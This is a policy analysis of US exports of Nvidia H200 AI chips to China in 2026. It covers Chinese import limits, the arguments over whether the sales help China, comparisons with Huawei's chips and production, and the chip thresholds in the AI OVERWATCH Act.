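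The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At the same price, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times what Nvidia has earned from licensed sales to China, so Nvidia or its partners probably still own most of them. Tom's Hardware wrote in August that Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may be the same chips.

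If the chips reached Hong Kong by the route that the January rule requires, they incurred the 25 percent tariff when they entered the United States for testing. On $18 billion of chips, the tariff would be $4.5 billion, though it could be less if the customs value was lower than the sale price. That is a lot to pay for goods that China might never admit, which is a reason to be careful with the $18 billion figure, since it rests on two anonymous sources.

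### Why Nvidia reports $2.4 billion and forecasts nothing

Faisal wrote on December 4 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, but had still made $2.4 billion there in the last quarter from "less-advanced chip sales." It sounds as though the $2.4 billion came from a separate business selling weaker chips in China.

According to Kress's statement, quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the $2.4 billion came from licensed products in the Hopper family, which includes the H200. These products are "less advanced" only in comparison with Blackwell. Nvidia earned the money in the quarter that ended on October 25, and the forecast covers the following quarter. By November 17, Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China.

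The forecast in Nvidia's filing assumes no data center compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but Nvidia can still sell other products there. The assumption makes little difference to the forecast total of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, because another $2.4 billion would fit within that margin.

Nvidia may have a much larger business in China with a product less powerful than the H200. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules. The list price of the order is over $35 billion, about 15 times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. However, the order is not yet revenue. How much of it Nvidia's forecast leaves out depends on when the company delivers the cards and whether it counts them as data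 center products.

Kress did not explain why the H200 shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. She had taken over days earlier, after Huang resigned over a personal scandal, and Caixin saw the new management as more cautious about China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* also reported that the scandal had brought more scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese sales. Nvidia had a commercial reason to stop as well, because Beijing was not letting in the chips it had already made. Reports of the halt describe the American approvals as still in place, so Washington does not seem to have ordered it. Huang was back as chief executive by the Senate hearing of December 3, but Faisal's report the next day still described the sales as stopped.

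### The meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump announced the H200 policy after a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, and Reuters says Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement. If that is correct, China declined to use most of a concession it had negotiated.

When Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed for votes on export control bills. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls." Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

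The visit did not open the Chinese market to the H200. Six weeks later Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, and two weeks after that Nvidia confirmed it had stopped shipping. The visit also did not stop the United States from adding restrictions. On November 19, BIS tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. At either meeting, Trump could have offered better chips or withdrawn the H200 without asking Congress, which was Warren's complaint. On the evidence so far, he made his large concession on chips after the 2025 summit, and the 2026 visit changed little.

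### What a congressional check would have changed

The US government kept Blackwell chips out of China, at least through legal channels, and closed off most Chinese-owned data centers abroad. It also kept out the H200 until January 2026, and its license terms then delayed sales for some months. Since May, the Chinese government has been the main obstacle to H200 sales on the mainland, and Nvidia's own decision became another obstacle in November.

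If the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in force from January, its ban on stronger chips would have made little difference, because BIS already presumed it would deny licenses for them. Its requirement of 30 days' notice for the H200 would have delayed each license by about a month, while Chinese buyers were waiting much longer for their own government's approval.

Lawmakers would have gained more from the information. The press named several buyers in May, but the licensing records became public only in November. With advance notice, the responsible committees could have objected to particular buyers, including companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, before BIS approved them.

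To stop the sales altogether, Congress would have had to pass a resolution and probably override a veto. Doing so for every license would have prevented Chinese buyers from getting roughly 100,000 H200s. That is a small part of what BIS approved, but it is a lot of computing power for China, roughly a quarter of what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

The effect would have been several times larger if Beijing had let in every chip that BIS licensed, and Beijing could still do so. The chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States. If their licenses remain valid, China could receive several hundred thousand more H200s without BIS approving another sale, and a review that applied only to new licenses would not cover them.

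## The case for and against selling H200 chips to China

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. They disagree about what Chinese companies will do without the H200 and how much they could do with it.

The best-known supporters of the sales are Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and White House adviser David Sacks. The case for selling runs like this:

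- Chinese AI developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, and their orders will help Huawei improve.
- Developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which gives the United States a hold over Chinese AI.
- The sales bring in money that American chipmakers can spend on research.
- The H200 is a generation old, so selling it gives away little.

The opponents include Mast, the bill's sponsor; McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations; Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. They answer:

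- Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else.
- Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet the need, so each H200 adds to China's total.
- The chips that train a chatbot can also serve the Chinese military and intelligence services.
- China will go on building its own chip industry however many Nvidia chips it buys.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD profit from the sales, while Khawam points out that AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). But Nvidia, whose sales he was criticizing, is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted.

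### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Huang restated the case for sales in remarks prepared for a House interview on December 1, 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier, and warned the United States not to "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China." Sacks and the White House add that China will find it harder to overtake the United States in chips if it depends on American technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*.

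This could work, because developers tune their software to particular chips and lose time and money when they switch. Paul Triolo, who doubts that China needs American chips, says in Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and weaken the incentive to adapt software to them. But he gives this as a reason Beijing would refuse the purchases. The Chinese government can foresee the dependence as well as Sacks can, and it decides what enters the country. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump said that China had not bought H200s "because they chose not to. They want to try and develop their own."

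Washington also weakened its position by banning the H20 and then allowing it again. Brookings argues that this taught Chinese officials not to rely on a chip that the United States might withdraw. Such leverage is hard to keep because each use gives the buyer another reason to find a different supplier.

The Institute for Progress thinks H200 sales would not slow Huawei down, because Chinese demand so far exceeds Chinese output that Huawei can sell everything it makes anyway. Beijing also guarantees buyers for Chinese chips through procurement rules and limits on imports. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei* likewise saw room for both American and Chinese chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." Counterpoint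 Research, however, judged in *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan* that the H200 complicates China's push to supply itself with AI chips.

The events of 2026 mostly support the opponents of the sales. Beijing let in a few H200s for training and steered inference toward Chinese processors, so it got some American chips without giving up its own chip program.

Huang is right, though, that Huawei has gained from Nvidia's absence. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate China's AI servers. By autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although reliable sales data are hard to get. DeepSeek has optimized its V4 model for Ascend chips. Export controls helped create this opening for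 Huawei, but Nvidia did not regain the market after Washington lifted its presumption of denial for the H200 in January.

Amodei objects to the sales even if they would make China dependent on American technology. According to Analytics India Magazine, he argues that spreading American technology may make sense for network equipment but not for AI, which could soon put the equivalent of "100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner" into data centers. If that forecast is right, influence over which software China uses does not justify selling it the chips. Huang's comparison with 5G is a better guide if AI turns out to be more like other technologies.

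### What the revenue is worth

In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said that export restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that pace, $50 billion a year would be about 11 percent of its sales, which is valuable but not essential to its research. Licensed H200 sales have brought in at most $3.3 billion over two quarters, and Nvidia recorded a $400 million charge related to the chip in the first half of its fiscal year.

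Sales to China also add revenue only if Nvidia has chips to spare. While manufacturing capacity is short, a chip made for China displaces one for an American customer, and Nvidia earns roughly the same either way. The revenue argument is therefore weak during a shortage and would get stronger if American demand fell. It is strongest for the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because Nvidia has already made them and could sell them without turning away American customers.

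### How much a chip one generation old gives away

When Trump approved the sales in December 2025, Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were still used for much of the most advanced AI work. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, mainly used Hopper chips. It also found that recent chip generations had been used to train frontier models for about four years on average.

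Companies can link many slower chips together, so the cost of a given amount of computing matters more than the speed of one chip. The Institute for Progress compared the H200 with the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. For training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 delivers about 70 percent as much performance per dollar, so a Chinese company could match an American cluster of B300s by spending roughly 50 percent more. For inference, the two chips offer similar performance per dollar on many workloads, though the B300 offers up to five times as much on the workloads that suit it best.

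Nvidia has advertised Blackwell as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. According to the Institute for Progress, most of that advantage comes from how Nvidia made the comparison. Nvidia ran a 4-bit model on the Blackwell chips and an 8-bit one on the H200, chose a workload that benefits from Blackwell's larger networks, and ignored price. In a different Nvidia comparison, which Counterpoint Research reproduces, a Blackwell B200 has only 3.1 times the H200's throughput.

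The 70 percent estimate would no longer hold if developers learned to train leading models with 4-bit numbers, because Blackwell chips can calculate in that format but Hopper chips like the H200 can't. The H200 would then deliver only about 20 percent as much training per dollar as Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no company training this way at scale.

It expected Hopper chips to remain useful for frontier training through 2026, which is almost over. Nvidia had also scheduled its next generation, Vera Rubin, for late 2026. The claim that the H200 gives China little advantage was therefore weak when Trump made the decision, but it becomes stronger as American chips advance. Chinese buyers, however, are choosing between the H200 and Chinese chips.

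### How Huawei's chips compare

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | About 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Lower than the 910C | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Lower than the 910C | 4.0 |

The numbers for the 910C are based on the Institute for Progress's estimate that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more bandwidth than the 910C. Huawei announced the bandwidth of the two newer chips, planned for 2026, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* in Tom's Hardware.

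In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), the fullest version of the case against sales, McGuire notes that Huawei's newer chips have less computing power than its 910C and treats this as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. Most 910Cs may contain dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, from which Huawei obtained nearly three million.

On paper, Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's computing power, but it does worse in practice. DeepSeek researchers found that it performed 60 percent as well as the H100, which computes as fast as the H200. Huawei's software also fails often and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. The Institute for Progress says that, as a result, Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

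Huawei's 950DT has 83 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth, so Huawei should be closer to Nvidia in inference than in training. That fits Beijing's policy of reserving inference for Chinese processors.

At the end of 2025, McGuire and the Institute for Progress both relied on Huawei's published roadmap, which had no chip to match the H200 until the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters. If Huawei keeps to the new date, the chip will arrive in early 2027, and the H200's lead over Chinese chips may be shorter than opponents of the sales expected. Huawei also conceded that supply cannot keep up with demand, so even a domestic chip as good as the H200 would not end the shortage.

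### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The Commerce Department said that June that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. But much of that output would use dies stockpiled from TSMC, so the projection is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make on their own.

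Part of the confusion comes from counting dies rather than finished chips. A 910C contains two dies, and a die is useless for AI without high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity that it would no longer be the bottleneck.

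Other reports give a less optimistic view of the factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does with similar technology. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC.

Huawei planned to distribute about 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Its competitor Cambricon aimed for 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but the two companies compete for SMIC's capacity and need scarce memory. Actual output could fall well short of these plans.

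McGuire uses two scenarios to account for the uncertainty. Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 in the median case and 2 million in the high case. In both, Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips, 50 percent more than in 2025, and a fifth of them are a new model. In the high case, Huawei produces about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These percentages are half as large in the median case because Huawei makes half as many chips.

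The H200 sales fit on the same scale. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would equal about 9 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. In proportion, the 890,000 or so that the January rule might allow would equal 2.7 percent, and the roughly 100,000 that Chinese customers had bought by late October would equal 0.3 percent. Exports at the cap would have more than doubled China's supply in McGuire's median case. Actual deliveries added about 15 percent. (They are worth more, about a quarter, against CNAS's lower forecast of Chinese output.)

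McGuire's percentages use TPP, which scores each chip by its best result at any bit length. The B300 runs 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones, which raises its TPP by half and overstates its lead in 8-bit work. But correcting for this would not change the conclusion, because Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei even in the high case. The gap extends to data centers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center in November 2026.

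Chinese factories cannot currently meet Chinese demand, and nobody knows whether they will be able to by 2028. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal for the Chinese chip industry to be more than 70 percent self-sufficient by that year. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* advises taking the goal seriously, while McGuire expects the gap to keep growing because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

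### China's share with and without H200 imports

Epoch AI's estimates from early 2025, which CNAS used to calculate the export cap, leave China with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. That figure covers chips that were already running. The Institute for Progress instead compared how much of the computing power made in 2026 each country would get:

| Scenario for 2026 | U.S. lead with 8-bit numbers | U.S. lead with 4-bit numbers | China's share of the two countries' total |
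|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 times | 49 times | 2 to 5 percent |
| H200 exports without limits | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times | 13 to 43 percent |

The ranges in the second row reflect different levels of Chinese demand. The Institute for Progress assumed that Beijing would subsidize purchases by up to $15 billion and that, in some scenarios, factories would make fewer Blackwell chips for the United States to make Hoppers for China. It also assumed that China would smuggle in some Blackwells while buying H200s. The first row includes no smuggling, so exports account for only part of the difference between the rows.

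The US capped the volume of sales in its January rule, and Beijing held most of the chips back. McGuire's scenario of 3 million H200s has not happened. If four Chinese companies had divided that many equally, each could have built a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest of late 2025, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. In August, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 H200s each.

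### What limits Chinese developers

Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the lack of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI." The Chinese developer DeepSeek also named computing power as its biggest constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. A month later, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, citing the same shortage. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* reported that training still favors chips like the H100 and H200.

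Companies that want permission to import chips have a reason to complain about shortages. But the high asking prices for H200 servers on the mainland suggest that the shortage is real.

How much the shortage holds China back is harder to judge. Brookings puts Chinese models only months behind American ones and calls DeepSeek's V4 close to the frontier. If computing power decided everything, China should be further behind, because it has so much less. Brookings also thinks Beijing cares less about having the best model than about spreading good ones through the economy, where China has the advantage of cheap models and more than twice as much electricity generation as the United States.

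In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei attributes the small gap to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the frontier but not past it, because they need a stronger model to copy. On this view, American chips could allow them to pass the frontier.

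The two sides disagree partly about how much computing power will matter in the future. McGuire notes that the computing power used to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continues, China's shortage should hold its developers back more. If better methods let developers train comparable models with less computing power, or if most customers are satisfied with a model a few months old, selling or withholding H200s matters less than either side claims.

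### Military and intelligence use

At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Warren said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Supporters of the sales do not defend military use either, but they dispute that it happens or that stopping the sales would prevent it.

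In a post quoted by Khawam, Mast accused Nvidia of fighting to supply millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent." The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, and Tencent has received H200s. The listing is evidence of military ties, but it does not show how Tencent uses those chips, and there is no publicly known case so far of the Chinese military using a licensed H200. The evidence that the military wants Nvidia chips is stronger. Brookings cites reports that military-linked institutions still try to buy them, and some analysts infer that these institutions have no realistic alternative. Triolo disagrees, arguing that Chinese chips can now meet military and intelligence needs.

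Huang has become less confident on this subject. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) describes his earlier assurances that China was not training its weapons on American chips and that nobody was diverting Nvidia's products there. In the December 1 interview, Huang said he did not know whether the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and deferred to the government on the question, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Two days after the interview, he told senators he now believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

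This change concerns the facts of smuggling, and Huang still supports the sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Selling H200s to China is compatible with both principles.

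How much the H200 matters to China's military depends on what the military wants to do. Analyzing satellite images or steering drones might take only a few thousand chips, which the government could set aside from domestic production or buy from smugglers, so a ban on H200 sales would do little to stop those uses. Amodei worries more that a Chinese company will secretly train a frontier model for the military. That would take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the total number in China would matter, regardless of who was licensed to buy them.

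### How many chips would matter

Some analysts think the whole debate should be about how many chips the United States sells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes that export rules protect America's lead in total computing power instead of trying to keep China's chips one generation behind.

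McGuire rejects that kind of compromise and would ban all exports of AI chips to China, arguing that no rule that permits sales can be both enforceable and protect national security. But McGuire's forecast of the damage assumed 3 million H200s in the first year, and Sacks's theory also requires large sales, since a country does not become dependent on chips it hardly uses. The roughly 100,000 chips sold are too few to test either prediction properly. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, China would have about 700,000. That would still be at the lower end of Carnegie's range, but nearly twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

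## Which chips the bill covers and which it bans

Lawmakers have rewritten the AI OVERWATCH Act several times since Representative Brian Mast introduced it. The versions differ on which chips the Commerce Department could still license for sale to China.

| Text | Date | Commerce may license after notice | Commerce must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced | December 18, 2025 | All advanced data-center chips | None |
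| H.R. 6875, committee version | January 21, 2026 | H200 class | Stronger chips and most new ones |
| S. 4456, the Senate bill | April 30, 2026 | Same | Same |
| Mast's proposed amendment to the House defense bill | June 27, 2026 | Same | Same |
| Version in the Senate defense bill | July 14, 2026 | "Less advanced" chips | The most advanced chips, for 18 months |
| Final defense bill | Not yet released on December 4, 2026 | Reportedly, other advanced chips | Reportedly, Blackwell-class chips, for at least 18 months |

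The official text of H.R. 6875 dates its introduction to December 18, although some accounts say December 19.

### From one tier to two

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), treated all advanced data-center chips alike, as "covered integrated circuits" (covered chips). The Commerce Department would have had to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing a covered chip for a country of concern. It could then have approved a Blackwell chip on the same terms as an H20, unless Congress enacted a resolution to stop the sale.

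The committee's version added a ban on a new class of "restricted integrated circuits," or restricted chips, for which Commerce must refuse every license to a country of concern. The H200 rule, which had taken effect six days earlier, set a ceiling of 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, starts its ban at the same number, as does Mast's proposal for the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

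That overlap was at least partly deliberate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as codifying "important national security requirements" from the H200 rule. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will deny licenses for chips above 21,000, but it can make an exception or change the threshold, and the bill would remove both options.

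A stricter amendment proposed a few months earlier, in September 2025, would have made it American policy to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The AI OVERWATCH Act instead uses 21,000, the limit the administration had just set, so its ban does not cover the H200.

### The tests for a covered chip

The thresholds for a covered chip are the same in H.R. 6875 as introduced, S. 4456 and Mast's amendment. A chip needs to meet only one of these tests:

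- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) of 1,100 or more, or a sum of the two of 1,700 or more

The bill's three computing tests cover exactly the same chips as the four rows of the 2023 BIS table. The table has an extra row because it sorts chips into an upper and a lower tier, which the bill merges.

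The bandwidth tests are an addition to that table. The limit on the sum covers chips designed to fall just under both separate limits. For example, a chip with memory bandwidth of 1,300 gigabytes per second and link bandwidth of 1,000 would be under each limit, but its total of 2,300 would exceed the limit on the sum.

The bill can also cover a chip because of its place on the Commerce Department's control list, even if the chip falls below the bill's technical thresholds. The bill names 3A090 and 4A090, the list's two main entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them, and adds anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar." It does not define how similar a product must be. If BIS read that phrase broadly, Nvidia could hardly rely on a chip being one point below a threshold, but BIS could also read it narrowly.

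The bill also covers products that contain a covered chip, such as a server with eight H200s. The server's chips have a combined TPP of about 127,000, but the bill applies the limit of 21,000 to each chip separately, so the server is a covered product and not a restricted one.

### The tests for a restricted chip

Every restricted chip is also a covered chip. S. 4456 and Mast's amendment restrict a chip of any age if it has

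- a TPP of 21,000 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 21 or more.

The density test stops a manufacturer from getting under the TPP limit by selling half a chip. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has two dies and a TPP of 36,000. A one-die version would have a TPP of 18,000, which is under the limit, but it would also have half the silicon, so its density would be the same as the full chip's. To get below a density of 21, the die would have to be larger than 857 square millimeters, and standard lithography machines can print at most about 858 in one exposure. For a chip with a single large die, the density test lowers the effective TPP limit from 21,000 to about 18,000.

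The bill is stricter on chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, and restricts any that meet even one of the three *computing* tests for a covered chip. The limit on TPP alone falls from 21,000 to 4,800. Khawam says the rule is meant to stop manufacturers from designing chips that fall just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

This means that, above the computing thresholds, Commerce could keep licensing the H200 and other qualifying chips already for sale at the start of 2026, but no newer ones. The bill doesn't define when a revised version of an old chip counts as a new one. For example, an H200 with faster memory might count as the same circuit in a new package or as a chip "first marketed" in 2027.

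The rule for new chips has no bandwidth test, so a new chip with little computing power and very fast memory is covered but not restricted.

### Six chips put through the tests

The last two chips in this table are hypothetical and are assumed to go on sale in 2027. The figures for the real chips come from their manufacturers' specifications, except for two speeds. The B200's speed comes from SemiAnalysis, and the H20's comes from Chiao, who was repeating a rumor.

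| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, because of bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Under 21 if its dies total more than 1,000 mm² | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Not needed | 8,000 | Restricted |
| New chip A | 20,900 | 20 | 6,000 | Restricted, because it is new |
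| New chip B | 2,368 | 2.9 | 8,000 | Covered, because of bandwidth |

None of the three computing tests covers the H20, because Nvidia designed it to fall just outside the same thresholds in the 2023 rule. But its memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit of 1,400, so on these figures the bandwidth tests clearly cover it, although Khawam wrote only that they "may still capture" it.

The H200 and the MI325X are both close to the ban's limits. The H200 is well below the total processing performance (TPP) limit of 21,000, but its performance density is only 8 percent below the density limit. The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit. Khawam classifies it as covered rather than banned, which implies that its silicon area is large enough to keep its density under 21.

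Chip A has the same computing power as AMD's MI325X and would be just as useful in a Chinese data center. Commerce could license the MI325X after notifying Congress, because it was on sale before 2026, but would have to refuse chip A. This cutoff prevents Nvidia from designing a cheaper and more efficient chip with a TPP of 20,900 and selling it in China year after year, although the result looks arbitrary for any single pair of chips.

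Chip B shows where the rule stops working. It is an H20 with memory twice as fast. Because the rule for new chips reuses the thresholds that Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid, a second H20 would avoid them as well. And such a chip could be very good at inference. It could read a 70-gigabyte model from memory in about 9 milliseconds, against 15 for the H200. It would produce text for a single user faster than the H200 does, with 15 percent of the H200's computing power. (With many users at once, the H200's stronger processor would be an advantage again.)

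The ban would not cover chip B, though Commerce would have to notify Congress before licensing it, and BIS could refuse the license under its own policy. Yet the ban would cover a new chip with a TPP of only 1,600, about a tenth of the H200's, if its die were 500 square millimeters or smaller. Banning new chips with more memory bandwidth than the H200 would close this gap. The sponsors could have copied the bandwidth limit in the H200 rule, which reserves case-by-case review for chips below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

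### Chips that are not for data centers

All three texts exclude chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center," such as those for video games. S. 4456 and Mast's amendment apply the exclusion to restricted chips as well as covered ones.

BIS controls a gaming chip if its TPP reaches 4,800, whereas the bill exempts such chips whatever their TPP. A graphics card with a TPP of 25,000 would fall outside the bill as long as its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. BIS would still control the card, but under rules that BIS can change.

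The exclusion depends on how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip, not on how the buyer uses it. That could matter for the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered from Nvidia. If Nvidia designed and marketed the card only for workstations, the bill would not cover it, even if buyers used it in data centers. If Nvidia also marketed it for servers, the numerical tests would apply. It could even be a restricted chip if it first went on the market after January 1, 2026.

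Unlike the original bill, S. 4456 and Mast's amendment also exclude central processing units, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. This is probably because the bandwidth tests could otherwise cover server processors, which can move a lot of data without being much use for training AI.

### Which buyers count

The license requirement and the ban apply if the recipient is located in a country of concern, is headquartered there, or has an ultimate parent company headquartered there. They cover exports from the United States, reexports, and transfers within a country.

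A subsidiary of ByteDance in Singapore would therefore count as a Chinese buyer, because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. An American or German company's office in Shanghai would also count, because of its location. Commerce could license H200s for either one after notifying Congress, but it could not license a Blackwell server even for the American company's engineers in Shanghai.

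The countries of concern in S. 4456 are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The secretary of state could add others from an existing BIS list of countries under arms embargoes. The original bill also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro and had no procedure for adding countries.

A Chinese company could avoid these provisions by renting computing time abroad. If a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys Blackwell chips and sells computing time on them to Alibaba, the chips never go to a Chinese entity. Neither S. 4456 nor Mast's amendment restricts such rentals. Faisal reports that the final version will include language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on remote access to chips in overseas data centers. BIS already restricted some of these rentals in a November 2026 rule, but a statute would make the restriction harder to withdraw.

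### Who may change the thresholds

S. 4456 and Mast's amendment fix the thresholds for at least two years. The clock starts when the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," a plan for staying ahead of China. Beginning 24 months later, the head of BIS could add to the technical limits or modify them, for both covered and restricted chips, under several conditions:

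- The change must pose "no adverse impact" on national security.
- At least 30 days before it takes effect, the commerce secretary must consult the two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy.
- The Operating Committee for Export Policy, a panel of the agencies that review export licenses, must approve the change by majority vote.
- BIS must publish it in the Federal Register.

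The original bill would have let BIS act after 18 months with only the committee vote. The added conditions slow a change but don't give Congress a veto. The agencies on the panel all answer to the president, and the bill doesn't specify who decides whether a change would harm national security. A president determined to raise the limits could probably do so after 24 months.

Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy. Commerce could not change the limits until two years after delivering it, and would have to refuse all licenses for covered chips until two weeks after delivering it. An administration that wanted to sell chips would have good reason to finish quickly. To change the limits before Trump leaves office on January 20, 2029, it would have to deliver the strategy by January 20, 2027. Khawam therefore expected the limits to stay fixed for most of Trump's second term.

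The lock applies to both stricter and looser limits, but it would hinder BIS much less in tightening them. BIS could still refuse any license and write stricter rules of its own under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It could also extend the bill to new types of chips by adding them to entry 3A090, because the bill refers to that entry without fixing what it contains.

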